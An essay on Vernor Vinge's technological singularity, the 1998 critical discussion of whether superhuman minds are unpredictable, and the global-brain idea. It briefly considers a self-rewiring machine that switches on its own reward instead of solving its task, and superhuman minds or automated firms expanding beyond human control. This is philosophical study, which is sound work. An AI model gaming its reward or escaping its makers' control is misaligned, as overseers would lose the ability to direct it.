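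Vinge calls this kind of mind, human in its workings but much faster, "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity is "more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind", though he finds it hard to say what it would be like. To show the difference, he imagines greatly speeding up a dog's mind and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever produce a human insight. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours. The dog might by then know every smell in the neighbourhood, but it would not have worked out why the moon has phases. Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, so the dog lacks a certain organisation that extra time does not supply.

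Weak superhumanity would also make forecasting harder. Such a mind would do a million years of thinking in a calendar year, so predicting what it will believe next year would be like predicting what humans will believe a million years from now. But this difficulty comes from speed, which the growth-based account already covers, and people could remove it by slowing the mind down until it was something like another person. Slowing down a strongly superhuman mind would not help them, just as a dog does not understand a lecture better when the lecturer speaks slowly. The prediction-based account therefore depends on strongly superhuman minds.

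A fast mind may even become easier to predict as it ages, because it may start to repeat itself. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time. For a mind running a million times faster than normal, three weeks is about 57,000 years. Later in the essay he writes that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

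What is true of the dog may not be true of people, however. The roboticist Hans Moravec spoke at the same symposium, and NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the published proceedings, includes a panel discussion in which he treated speed as a large part of intelligence. He argued that people with enough paper and sharp pencils can handle almost arbitrarily big problems and are limited mainly by time, so a machine with more memory and speed is smarter. Geoffrey Landis, the engineer who led the discussion, objected that relativity would have been an impressive achievement even if Einstein had needed fifty years. His example shows that people don't judge intelligence by speed alone, but it doesn't show that some ideas are out of reach at any speed.

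Moravec's example of pencils reflects a real difference between species. People, unlike dogs, can write down half-finished thoughts and read the notes of someone who died a century ago. With notes and unlimited time, people could perhaps understand any idea. But nobody who lives for eighty years can understand an idea that takes 10,000 years of study, so much of Vinge's distinction still holds in practice. Neither Moravec nor Vinge had evidence about where the limit of human understanding lies.

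Vinge made a remark on the same panel that also weakens his case. He said that the makers of a machine with merely human intelligence would not understand it, much as parents don't fully understand their children. If so, failing to understand what one has created is ordinary and can't be enough to make a singularity. Parents can still predict a good deal about a child, because the child's mind is like their own. The makers of a strongly superhuman mind would not have that advantage.

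### Copied and merged minds

The dog example concerns what a mind can think, but the last part of Vinge's essay turns to values. He supposes that everything goes as well as anyone could hope, so that people become their own successors, treat kindly those who decline to change, and live for as long as the universe can support them. Their minds must keep growing, or they will repeat themselves like tape loops. When a mind that has grown enough looks back, Vinge (1993) asks in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" On this view, people might be unable to foresee even what they themselves will care about.

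Vinge expects the greater change to come from communication. Speech carries roughly 40 bits per second. He writes that a direct link to the brain carrying 100 would already help stroke patients, and that a link through the optic nerve might carry a million. Strongly superhuman minds could probably communicate at any of these rates and at much higher ones. Pieces of a self could then be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

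Suppose a lawyer named Maria splits into ten copies on Monday, one for each case, and the copies merge again on Friday. On Wednesday the fourth copy promises a client a refund, and the seventh forges a document. Does the merged Maria owe the refund? If a court imprisons her, it punishes nine copies who forged nothing, but if it lets her go, the forger goes unpunished. Participants in a workshop Moravec led at the symposium asked whether murder would be the same crime in a universe where people had back-up copies.

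Vinge concludes that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". That frame, he argues, assumes isolated, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow links. This is a stronger claim than saying nobody can guess the new minds' values. Asking whether they will be selfish assumes a stable boundary between self and others. If that boundary moves from hour to hour, the question may have no answer, just as 1/x has no value at zero.

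But Vinge thinks that "certain notions of ethics" would still apply in the new world, which would continue a tradition of change and cooperation that may be older than life. One possibility is a rule that distinguishes self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. This is true to some extent of the human brain, whose two halves are connected by about 200 million nerve fibres and normally act as one person, while two people in conversation remain separate. In the NASA text he also mentions the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributes to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He also thinks that much of what people value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never disappear. These are vague forecasts about what lies behind the wall, so in practice Vinge holds the weak form of unpredictability in this part of the essay.

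A network that wakes up together with its users would be a merged mind of this kind, but Vinge says very little about what it would want. He doesn't explain how its goals would form or how they would differ from those of its users. In the symposium text, he remarks that some would see even an internet that "wakes up along with all mankind" as a nightmare, but *Technological Singularity* omits this remark.

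Moravec was willing to predict the goals of superhuman minds. He expected companies to become fully automated and then compete for territory in space, because those that expanded fastest would come to dominate, whatever their makers had intended. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, replied that computers have no drive to reproduce and would cooperate or stagnate unless someone programmed them to compete. Vinge thought the makers of the first successful robots would probably want them to be competitive. But he added that bacteria swap genes, and that among minds that shared information and success just as freely, competition would not look the way animals such as humans expect.

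### The argument in six steps

Vinge never sets out his argument in order. It can be reconstructed like this:

| Step | Vinge's support for it | Does it rest on an analogy with animals? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will create minds more intelligent than their own. | Steadily improving hardware and four separate routes | No |
| 2. Those minds will then be the source of new inventions, including further minds. | Good's argument that designing machines takes intelligence | No |
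| 3. Some of them will differ from human minds in kind as well as speed. | The speeded-up dog | Yes |
| 4. People cannot foresee what a mind of a higher kind will think or want. | The gap between humans and other animals | Yes |
| 5. Such minds will copy, merge and resize themselves. | The expected growth of communication between minds | No |
| 6. Human ideas of self, good and evil assume separate and lasting minds. | Reflection on those ideas | No |

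If all six hold, the models that people now use, including their moral ones, will not fit the world that follows.

The third and fourth steps, which support the claim about foresight, are the ones that depend on comparisons with animals. Vinge acknowledges that he has "only analogies to point to" for what happens a month or two, or a day or two, after the singularity, and offers the rise of humankind as one. He also applies this analogy to goals, writing that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

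Vinge's analogy with animals supports less than he takes from it. A dog has no idea what its owner does at the office, but it knows roughly when she will come home, that she will feed it, and whether she is fond of it. The analogy suggests that a lesser mind can't foresee a greater one's ideas but may learn a good deal about its habits and how it feels towards the lesser mind. The argument that a greater mind's values are unpredictable therefore has to rely on the fifth and sixth steps, which don't use the analogy. Those steps apply only to minds that merge, and a single superhuman machine might have no reason to merge.

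Makers might also choose a machine's values themselves. Vinge discusses building rules into a superhuman mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and imagines a willing servant a thousand times more capable than its owner. The result would be "a new universe we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods". People there would know what the gods valued but still not understand the world around them. Vinge rejects the plan because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would build dangerous ones. This economic argument leaves open whether people could know a mind's values by setting them.

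### Speed in the same essay

None of the six steps includes a claim about speed, but Vinge also claims that the change will be very fast. Greater minds will drive progress more quickly and create still greater minds "on a still-shorter time scale". People may have to throw away the old rules "in the blink of an eye", in an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control. Developments once expected in a million years will probably arrive within the next century. He then writes that it is fair to call the event a singularity, so a reader could easily conclude that he calls it that because of its speed.

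Vinge uses the word "essence" twice, for two different things. In his comment on von Neumann, the essence of the singularity is superhumanity. Two pages later, where he describes a world in which hardware stops improving, it is the "intellectual runaway". If every superhuman mind quickly built a better one, as Good expected, both would occur. But the essay doesn't settle whether there would be a singularity if a superhuman mind arrived and then found the next improvement slow and difficult.

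Some readers had already defined the singularity by its speed. In "The Gentle Seduction", a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, a character describes Vinge's singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. Vinge later put less weight on speed. In the slides for a 2005 talk, he includes both a "hard takeoff" of less than 100 hours and a "soft takeoff" that takes years and whose start and end people might still dispute. He describes the singularity there as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

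## The 1998 dispute over making unpredictability the definition

Vinge's essay leaves open whether unpredictability defines a singularity or only accompanies one. In 1997 one of his readers, Dan Clemmensen, told the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from their biological limits, that he used the word as Vinge did, for the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at the London School of Economics, replied that he disliked this definition because whether a singularity happened would depend on who was looking and when. If he found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if computing power exploded and the world changed at enormous speed. He wanted to keep the word for the explosion and call Clemmensen's concept "the horizon".

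The following year, Hanson gave the dispute a more formal setting. He thought discussions of the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine one idea properly, so he asked for comments on Vinge's version alone. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people and 13 sent commentaries. Good, Moravec, Drexler and Heylighen were among those who did not. Vinge answered all 13, and anyone on the Extropians list could join the discussion for two weeks in September. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, relayed Vinge's warning that university duties might make his replies slow or brief. Fifteen years later, Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) published eight of the commentaries in a book, in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

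In Vinge's experience, people usually doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He noticed that the most common complaint in 1998 was instead about his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Three claims under one name

Bostrom's commentary separates three claims: that technology will advance at extreme speed (verticality), that people will create a superhuman mind (superintelligence), and that nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell which of them were part of Vinge's definition. If a superhuman mind arrived and progress shot up, but people had foreseen the results correctly, would Vinge say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and he had misjudged what it would be like?

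Bostrom called the choice of definition a purely verbal question, worth settling only so that people didn't talk past one another. But if unpredictability is part of the definition, no successful forecast can show that singularities are predictable, because anything forecast successfully would not count as a singularity. Critics can test unpredictability if it is instead a separate claim about superhuman minds, and it may turn out to be false. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature, because that tended to create a mental block.

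The definition may also include too much. Patrick (2010), in *Awaiting the owl*, quotes Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who had not taken up Hanson's invitation, as saying that the singularity has already happened and that people call it the industrial revolution. He lists, among its features, technological growth too unpredictable for long-term extrapolation. A weaver in 1780 could not have described the railways and telegraph lines of 1880. Anyone who wants to exclude the industrial revolution has to add, as Vinge did, that a superhuman mind must be the cause, and then unpredictability alone no longer defines a singularity.

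Another commentator, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, divided singularities into three kinds in a different way, as the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported in his own commentary. In the Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable. At the Inflexion Point, accelerating progress begins to slow. The Wall, or prediction horizon, is the date after which events become too strange for people to predict or understand. Broderick pointed out that the Wall looks like the Transcension only because of our ignorance. A fisherman in Lisbon in 1480 could not have predicted what lay across the Atlantic, but the people who lived there were as human as he was.

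Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because it ends discussion. He complained that people say nobody can predict anything about the later world, much as believers say "It is the Will of God", and then stop thinking. He also thought the idea made them feel helpless.

### Steering without foresight

Bostrom put this complaint more exactly, arguing that anyone who accepts strong unpredictability has no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they cannot tell what difference their present actions would make.

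Suppose the builders of the first superhuman mind can switch it on now or spend two more years testing it. Jane accepts weak unpredictability and estimates that the tests would raise the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 45%. If enough depends on the outcome, that improvement justifies the delay. Ravi accepts strong unpredictability, so he has no grounds for giving the two plans different odds. The tests cost money and have no benefit that he can name, so he would switch the machine on today.

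This means that nobody can consistently hold the strong form while recommending precautions, and Vinge recommended precautions. The strong form could still be true, since a belief can be both discouraging and true. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for analysing the world after the singularity. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and that if the transition was slow, doing so would be "a matter of life and death". His answer makes sense only if speculation can improve the chances of survival.

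Bostrom (1997) also argues in *Predictions from Philosophy?* that the claim that people can't know anything about superhuman minds is itself a philosophical thesis and needs an argument. To show how one might reason about the motives of such minds, he imagines a machine that understands its own workings completely and can rewire itself, and whose makers reward it with pleasure for solving a physics problem. If pleasure is what it ultimately wants, it will switch the pleasure on directly and ignore the physics. If it keeps working on physics, it must therefore care about something outside itself. Bostrom can thus rule out one motive without knowing anything else about how the machine thinks.

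Bostrom made bolder forecasts in his commentary. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because more room and material would let it have more of whatever it values. At a tenth of the speed of light, the wave would take about a million years to cross the Milky Way, which is more than ten billion years old. He disagreed with Vinge, who had suggested that people see no sign of alien civilisations because the aliens have become too strange to interact with. Vinge replied that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain the silence better than the singularity does. Bostrom's forecast depends on the mind wanting something it can have more of, and a mind that wanted only to prove one theorem might never expand into space.

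### The track hypothesis

The most ambitious idea in Bostrom's commentary is that values determine where the world ends up. *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom 1997), a message to the list, sets out an early version through a deliberately silly story. In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions, A or B, eventually appears, with roughly equal probability. Its followers are so zealous and adaptable that they take over the Earth, using drugs and electrodes to keep their converts. They then start filling the universe with what they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions in praise of God A or God B.

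An observer who learned that religion A had won would know what the universe was going to contain, though not when the centrifuges would be finished or how they would work. Bostrom calls such a course of development a track, and its end state an attractor. A civilisation on a track is unlikely to leave it without a major outside event. Under the track hypothesis, the future contains one track or a small number of them.

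Bostrom argued that new technology makes people better at getting what they want and will in time also let them change what they want. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes could take a good enough drug and lose the craving. Many present desires might disappear in the same way. People who play golf because it is fun would presumably give it up if they could safely have much more fun by stimulating their brains directly. Bostrom supposed that only a few basic desires would survive, which would leave only a few possible outcomes for the world. The outcomes he listed include maximum pleasure, maximum consciousness, maximum reproduction, what people today want themselves to want, and annihilation, which few people want but which could happen anyway.

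The step from a few values to a few tracks is the weakest, because people can compromise. There are 3,003 ways to divide the world's resources in tenths among six values, and only six of them give everything to a single value. So the hypothesis holds only if one value wins outright, as religion A did. Bostrom suspected that there would not be several independent competing powers, but a reader who expects many companies and countries to have their own superhuman minds has less reason to believe in tracks.

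By 1998 he was arguing more directly that because people will build the superintelligence, they can influence its values, and its technology will let it arrange the world to suit those values. One could then predict the later world by working out the values of the people most likely to build the machine. He thought it could end up with other values only if they made a serious mistake. The prediction therefore depends on the builders' ability to give the machine the values they intend.

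Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who turned nineteen during the discussion, held nearly the opposite view, which he later abandoned. In his commentary, he assumed that moral questions have true answers and argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding them, so he warned against giving a machine any arbitrary goal. If he was right, the builders' values would be a poor guide to the outcome. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to expect a clever enough being to revolt and choose a worthier purpose. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

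Bostrom claimed to foresee values and, roughly, results, but not the ideas and feelings of the new beings. A forecaster who knew that the world was heading for maximum pleasure might still not be able to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most of it, or imagine how it would feel. Bostrom granted that in this sense the new beings could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

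### Goldfish, ants and universal computers

Vinge had compared people's understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson objected that this comparison depends on the idea that all creatures sit on one scale of intelligence and none can understand another much higher up. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no abstract thought at all. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and systems that can't, and people are already among those that can.

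In Hanson's view, then, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. His example was quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious thought. If an individual can't handle something complex, a group often can. He accepted that new kinds of mind might "thicken the fog of possibilities" ahead, but saw no sharp horizon that hid everything beyond it. He also reminded Vinge of the Tines, dog-like animals that think only in packs, which Vinge had invented for his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* using ordinary human concepts of mind.

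Hanson makes a good case that people could understand superhuman minds in general terms, but to predict a particular mind they would also need evidence about that mind. A psychologist may know how people come to hold their values and still not know what a stranger on the train cares about.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, argued that even creatures with no abstract thought can predict people better than the comparison implies. He allowed that insects probably understand nothing in our sense of the word, but said their instincts contain a rough model of the world, which should be judged by whether it works on people in its own terms. A butterfly treats any large animal as a possible threat, and a person with a net sometimes is one. Lice and cockroaches live very well off human beings. Finney concluded that people might likewise be like ants beside the new minds and still predict some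 simple things about them. Hanson called it "a nice analysis". Gerhard Kessell-Haak thought chimpanzees would make a better comparison, since they have complex social lives and a simple sense of self.

But Finney's insects are a biased sample, because he chose species that have done well around people. The Rocky Mountain locust swarmed over the American West in the trillions and died out around 1900, probably because settlers ploughed up the river valleys where it laid its eggs. Its instincts could not have prepared it for farming. A simple model of a greater mind may likewise predict that mind's habits correctly for centuries and then fail to predict the one action that matters.

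Damien Sullivan, another commentator, argued against Yudkowsky's belief in "Powers" that could think thoughts beyond human reach. He said that a dog can't count past whatever number its brain can handle, but people can reason about numbers of any size. He thought people could act as universal computers, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The difference between a person and a Power would then be like the difference between an old computer and a new one. Powers would be beyond human understanding only if the difference were more like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of such a difference. His thesis was that all undamaged people and other thinking beings "share the same area of comprehensibility", though he admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

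The argument establishes less than it seems to. Someone working through a computer program by hand at one step a second needs nearly 32 years for a billion steps, which a laptop does in about a second, and may still have no idea why the answer is right. Sullivan granted that some ideas might have more parts than a person can hold in mind, and that beings who think a thousand times faster could overwhelm everyone in practice. Vinge replied that he didn't expect superhumans to discover why the universe exists or to compute with infinite numbers. By then neither man was defending the extreme position, but they still differed over how much a human mind could grasp in a lifetime.

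### Limits on any mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, argued from limits that apply to any mind. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and, like Hanson, judged predictions by the probabilities they assign to different futures. By this standard, he found it ridiculous to say that people could predict nothing useful about a world run by superhuman machines, because they can at least rule out some possibilities.

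Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so there is good reason to think no mind will ever do either. In 1982, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology just by working out the consequences of what they already know.

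Nielsen's example from computer science is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit takes in ones and zeros, passes them through simple components called gates, and outputs a one or a zero. A computer with a full plan of the circuit can easily find the output by following the signal through the gates. In the succinct version, the computer gets only a short set of rules for drawing the plan, and a page of rules can describe a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ gates. A machine that processed a billion billion gates a second would need about 40,000 years to work through that circuit. Some circuits have shortcuts, but mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer has a fast method that works for all of them. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covers quantum computers, but for those he was relying on what most experts expected.

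Nobody can work out from these limits what a superhuman mind would want. Nielsen called them "arguably not so interesting" and wasn't sure how much anyone could say about the politics and economy of the post-singularity world. But they ruled out one of Vinge's earlier ideas, that after the singularity any goal a human could state and objectively measure would be attainable. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain.

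Nielsen also doubted that superhuman machines would take over everything that people care about. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that bacteria carry on in a world that humans believe they run. If the machines wanted a niche that people don't occupy, much of human life would stay as predictable as before, however strange the machines' thoughts were. Vinge agreed that people and superhumans might live side by side, and even that people might mistake a superhuman for a force of nature. He imagined the greatest minds preferring the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but added that second- and third-rate superhumans might unfortunately still be stuck on Earth.

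### A horizon for each observer

Bostrom had objected that the prediction-based definition depends on the observer. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, thought this was the idea's chief merit. He wanted to replace "singularity" with "Concept Horizon", because a horizon belongs to a particular observer, can be entered at many points and keeps moving. People forecast things like weather and oil prices, but he thought that ideas and social structures now drove civilisation, and that nobody had a good model of those. He concluded that for most people the singularity had already arrived.

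On the list, Lorrey took this further, arguing that as people become more intelligent they can also see farther ahead, so the singularity always stays in the future. He suggested that, to a remote tribe, internet users are already past it.

Vinge replied on 19 September that someone who became more than human would be right to call the change a horizon. He preferred "singularity" because "horizon" reminded him of past changes, which flexible human minds had coped with, and he expected the coming one to be more like the step from chimpanzee to human. He also doubted that the person who crossed it would still be the same person. He compared this to a child growing from a four-cell embryo, where it would be odd to say that the embryo had moved on to better things.

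Chislenko and Vinge may both be right, but about different people. The horizon of predictability keeps receding for people who improve along with the new minds, but people who stay as they are will reach it.

### What Vinge kept of the claim

In his reply, Vinge reduced his idea to two points. A few more years of technical progress could plausibly create superhuman intelligence, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The second point makes unpredictability an effect of the new minds, not the definition of the singularity. Vinge still said that a prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted the word to convey. But he explained the mathematical image as a place where "a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary", which, unlike an opaque wall, still allows the future to be described.

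Vinge treated Verticality, or extremely rapid technological progress, as a plausible side effect of superhuman minds. He argued by analogy with the past. Natural selection has to try everything out in reality, people can try things out far more quickly in their heads, and computers will run such trials faster still. Vinge partly answered Bostrom by making the superhuman mind the core of his idea and speed a consequence, but he didn't say whether an easily understood superhuman mind would count as a singularity.

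He also did not give up the strong form entirely. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human powers of thought could understand higher ones, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly, but his intuition was still against it. He thought, partly by analogy with distributed computer systems, in which many separate machines work on one task, that higher technologies might make possible ways of thinking radically different from ours. But he increasingly found a more "level-headed view" of superhumans plausible.

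Vinge imagined a superhuman that resembled a person but had extraordinarily good intuition, because it could sift vast amounts of information outside its awareness. Much human thought is also unconscious, as when an experienced nurse senses that a patient is about to get worse before she can say why. Vinge borrowed the idea of a mind as a society of many simpler agents from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. The self-aware agent at the top, which makes the decisions, might be no deeper than a person, while the society below it would be far more complex than ours.

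If superhumans were like this, people could ask one what it wanted and understand the answer, even though they could never follow how it reached its ideas. But the answer might be unreliable. People often misjudge their own motives, and the top agent might know no more about where its wishes came from than the nurse knows about her hunches.

Sullivan pointed out that large companies already work this way. A human chief executive bases decisions on far more processing than any one person could do, and the company can build an airliner that nobody fully understands. He concluded that much of the singularity had already happened. This is a serious problem for the strong form, because investors and rivals regularly predict what companies will do, often quite well. Vinge had come to like "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as one giant organism, and expected its arrival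 to be very gentle. He recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 conference who thought this version had happened centuries ago. Finney remembered that Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* also hints at a singularity in which technology, without advanced AI, joins people into a group mind.

The longest forecast in Vinge's reply is an essay he wrote for a British science-fiction convention in 1996. It describes a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, whose identities keep changing as the links between them change. Vinge added companies, whose knowledge usually survives when they fail, to his earlier comparison with bacteria that swap genes. He expected the losers among the new minds to keep taking part. Although he described the result at length, he called it beyond human knowing "in a sense".

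Vinge went on using the stronger word. In *Vernor Vinge*, Brand summarises a later talk in which Vinge still expected a transformation whose other side is "unknowable". Commentators kept the image too. Broderick (2012) writes that there may be no pattern to map on the far side, only "opacity".

The discussion on the list soon lost its focus. Hanson had asked specifically about Vinge's concept so that "singularity" would not come to mean whatever each person wanted. But Yudkowsky answered that he was asking about the real event, which Vinge had only noticed, not invented. He later posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each man sees the singularity "as if he himself had invented it": the mathematician sees models breaking down, the economist a revolution that proceeds at a knowable pace. In *Singularity Analysis*, a reply to several of the critics, even Yudkowsky (1998),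 the most radical of the commentators, offers what he calls educated guesses about life after the singularity.

By 7 September, Vinge had mostly convinced Hanson that he didn't literally mean "unknowable". Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", but he still disputed the timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of progress might produce a world that is very hard to imagine now, but Vinge seemed to expect one within a few years of the first superhuman machines. If Vinge's reason was that faster processors bring faster progress, Hanson had two objections. Progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

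Nine days later Vinge restated his two points and added that they left the form of the later world completely open. He said it was foolish to bet on his scenarios, but he ranked them. He thought a very sudden transition was the most likely, and a future with no singularity, because people fail to manage complex software, was the second most likely. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He said he had wrongly assumed that the concept was specific enough to keep a discussion on course, and that Vinge wouldn't defend his dramatic opinions about speed. Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

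## The global brain as a mind its members cannot foresee

Vinge listed a computer network that wakes up together with its users as one route to a superhuman mind, but he said little about what it would be like. Cyberneticians, who study how systems steer themselves towards goals, developed the idea further. Turchin, Heylighen and the American systems scientist Cliff Joslyn edited the Principia Cybernetica Project, an international network that began in 1990, according to CLEA's *evolution of complexity*. In 1996 Heylighen and Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, set up the Global Brain Group, an email list for people working on the subject. Heylighen held its first workshop in Brussels in 2001.

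The global brain version of the singularity keeps the outline of Vinge's argument but replaces the self-improving machine with a self-improving global brain. If humanity is turning into an organism, each person is like one of its cells and cannot be expected to know what the whole organism wants.

### How cells became organisms

Turchin set out the metasystem transition in his 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science*. Cadell Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, writes it as A1 + A2 + A3 = B, where the A's are separate systems and B is the system they form only when a new control coordinates them.

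Green algae are a good example. *Chlamydomonas* is a single cell that swims by beating two whip-like threads. It has to pull the threads in before it can divide, so it can't swim and reproduce at the same time. Its relative *Volvox carteri* is a ball of about 2,000 small cells and about 16 large ones, held together by jelly. Getting from the lone cell to the ball takes four steps:

1. **Copying.** A cell divides, and its daughters stay together instead of swimming off.
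2. **Control.** Something determines what each copy does. In *Volvox*, one gene stops the small cells from growing, so they never divide. They do the swimming, and the large cells do the reproducing.
3. **Selection of the whole.** Balls that swim and feed well leave more balls. The small cells die soon after the new balls hatch, but the design that produced them survives.
4. **Growth of the level below.** Once the control works, it pays to control more parts and more kinds of part. Turchin called this the branching growth of the penultimate level. A human body has more than 30 trillion cells of several hundred types.

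Turchin saw the evolution of animals as a series of such transitions, each adding control over what came before. His sequence, as reproduced in web3.lu's *Metasystem Transition* (2012), runs as follows: motion is the control of position, irritability controls motion, reflex controls irritability, association controls reflex, thought controls association, and culture controls thought. A dog pulls its paw away from a thorn by reflex and learns by association to avoid the bush. Its owner works out by thinking that the thorns come from her neighbour's hedge, and her culture leads her to write to him instead of destroying it.

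The dog's reflexes give no hint of letter-writing, which suggests why someone at one level might not foresee the next. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Future of Humanity*, Heylighen and Joslyn warn against naively extending past evolution into the future, because each new level follows "novel laws". But they say a theory has to make predictions, since that is what knowledge is for. They predict that ideas will replace genes as the main thing that evolves, that individuals will gain a kind of immortality through machines, and that a global brain will emerge. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory* says that extrapolating past transitions gives "a first glimpse" of what might come. According to organism.earth's *metasystem transition*, Turchin also used past leaps to speculate about future ones. All three treat unpredictability as an effect of a new level, and as only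 partial. They think people can know that a new level is coming and roughly what it will consist of, but not the laws it will follow.

Heylighen made the strongest statement of this kind in his 2007 paper. He expects a system that joins all of humanity to its technologies and most of the surrounding ecosystems, and that works at a level of intelligence, awareness and complexity "that we at present simply cannot imagine". He doesn't include goals or values in that list. He connects this with the growth curve that points to about 2040, but the argument from levels doesn't depend on the curve, because a global brain that took a thousand years to form would be just as far above its members.

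### The argument from parts to wholes

None of these authors explains in full why the members of a global brain could not foresee its goals. The argument would go like this:

1. Each part has goals at its own scale.
2. When parts join under a new control, the whole gains goals at a larger scale.
3. A part can represent only things at its own scale.
4. So no part can represent what the whole will want.

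This works well for cells. A kidney cell responds to the salt and hormones around it, while the person it belongs to wants to reach the café before it closes. Cafés and closing times play no part in the cell's chemistry, so it could never represent this goal. The goals of the whole may even conflict with what is good for the part. In the second month of pregnancy, for example, the cells between an embryo's future fingers die so that the fingers can separate.

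The claim that a whole gains goals of its own is less secure for a global brain than for a body. Animals want food because animals that didn't want it starved. In his 2007 paper, Heylighen says that everything natural selection produces has the implicit goal of fitness, meaning survival, reproduction and development. But selection needs a population, and while there have been countless *Volvox* balls, there is only one Earth. Heylighen thinks the global brain is very unlikely to split into rivals, because the less successful of two blocs would fall behind and have to open up to the other, as happened in the Cold War. If he is right, natural selection can't give the global brain goals as it did for bodies. The global brain would have to get them from its members, its builders or a contest among its own parts.

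People can represent things much larger than themselves, so the claim that a part can represent only things at its own scale is false for them. Schneider points out that an ant has no conception of how its colony works, but people have theories of markets, ecosystems and democracies. No one understands all of macroeconomics, but economists together know a good deal of it. A dozen members of a central bank's committee can discuss an economy of 300 million people, decide that prices are rising too fast and raise interest rates to slow inflation.

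The conclusion that members can't represent the goals of the whole at all is therefore too strong for people, but their model of the whole can be wrong. When Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, she asked why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. Members' forecasts can also change the whole, as when depositors who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

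### Whose values a global brain would have

Heylighen's answer goes against the idea that a global brain would have unforeseeable values. In his FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, he says that nobody can clearly imagine what it will look like, because the processes behind it are too complex and unpredictable, but that its goals and values will be "those of humanity". In his view, the global brain is not an autonomous entity and would cease to exist if people stopped using the network.

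Heylighen compares the global brain to a market, whose overall goal is to satisfy demand. If the public wants less pollution, the global brain will steer people towards cleaner products. It will also serve wishes that only a few people have, finding early jazz for one listener and baroque music for another, so its value system will be much more complex than any individual's. Like a market, it will sometimes produce side effects that nobody wants, such as booms and busts. Heylighen suggests that a body representing all users could correct them with new rules.

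The global brain's ideas would be harder to follow. Heylighen expects its decisions to rest on the knowledge and intentions of millions of people, which is too much for one person to take in, but he sees no limit in principle on understanding any one decision. Someone who asked why it had made a recommendation would get a list of reasons, and could keep asking for more until the list was too long to read. The global brain could then shorten the list to the most important reasons. For example, if it used 40,000 similar cases to advise Peter to have an operation, he couldn't read them all, but he could understand that patients his age who had the operation lived four years longer on average.

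On this account people can foresee a global brain's values better than its thoughts. The weak point is the phrase "those of humanity", because the wishes of a group's members don't always add up to a wish of the group. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cleo have money for a hospital, a school or a park. Each ranks the three as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hospital | School | Park |
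| Ben | School | Park | Hospital |
| Cleo | Park | Hospital | School |

Three people choosing whether to build a hospital, a school or a park can have preferences that form a circle. Two prefer the hospital to the school, two prefer the school to the park, and two prefer the park to the hospital. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such circles in 1785. If the three vote first between the hospital and the school, and then between the winner and the park, they build the park. If they start with the school and the park, they build the hospital. So a forecaster who knew every member's wishes would still have to know the voting procedure, which in a global brain is largely software.

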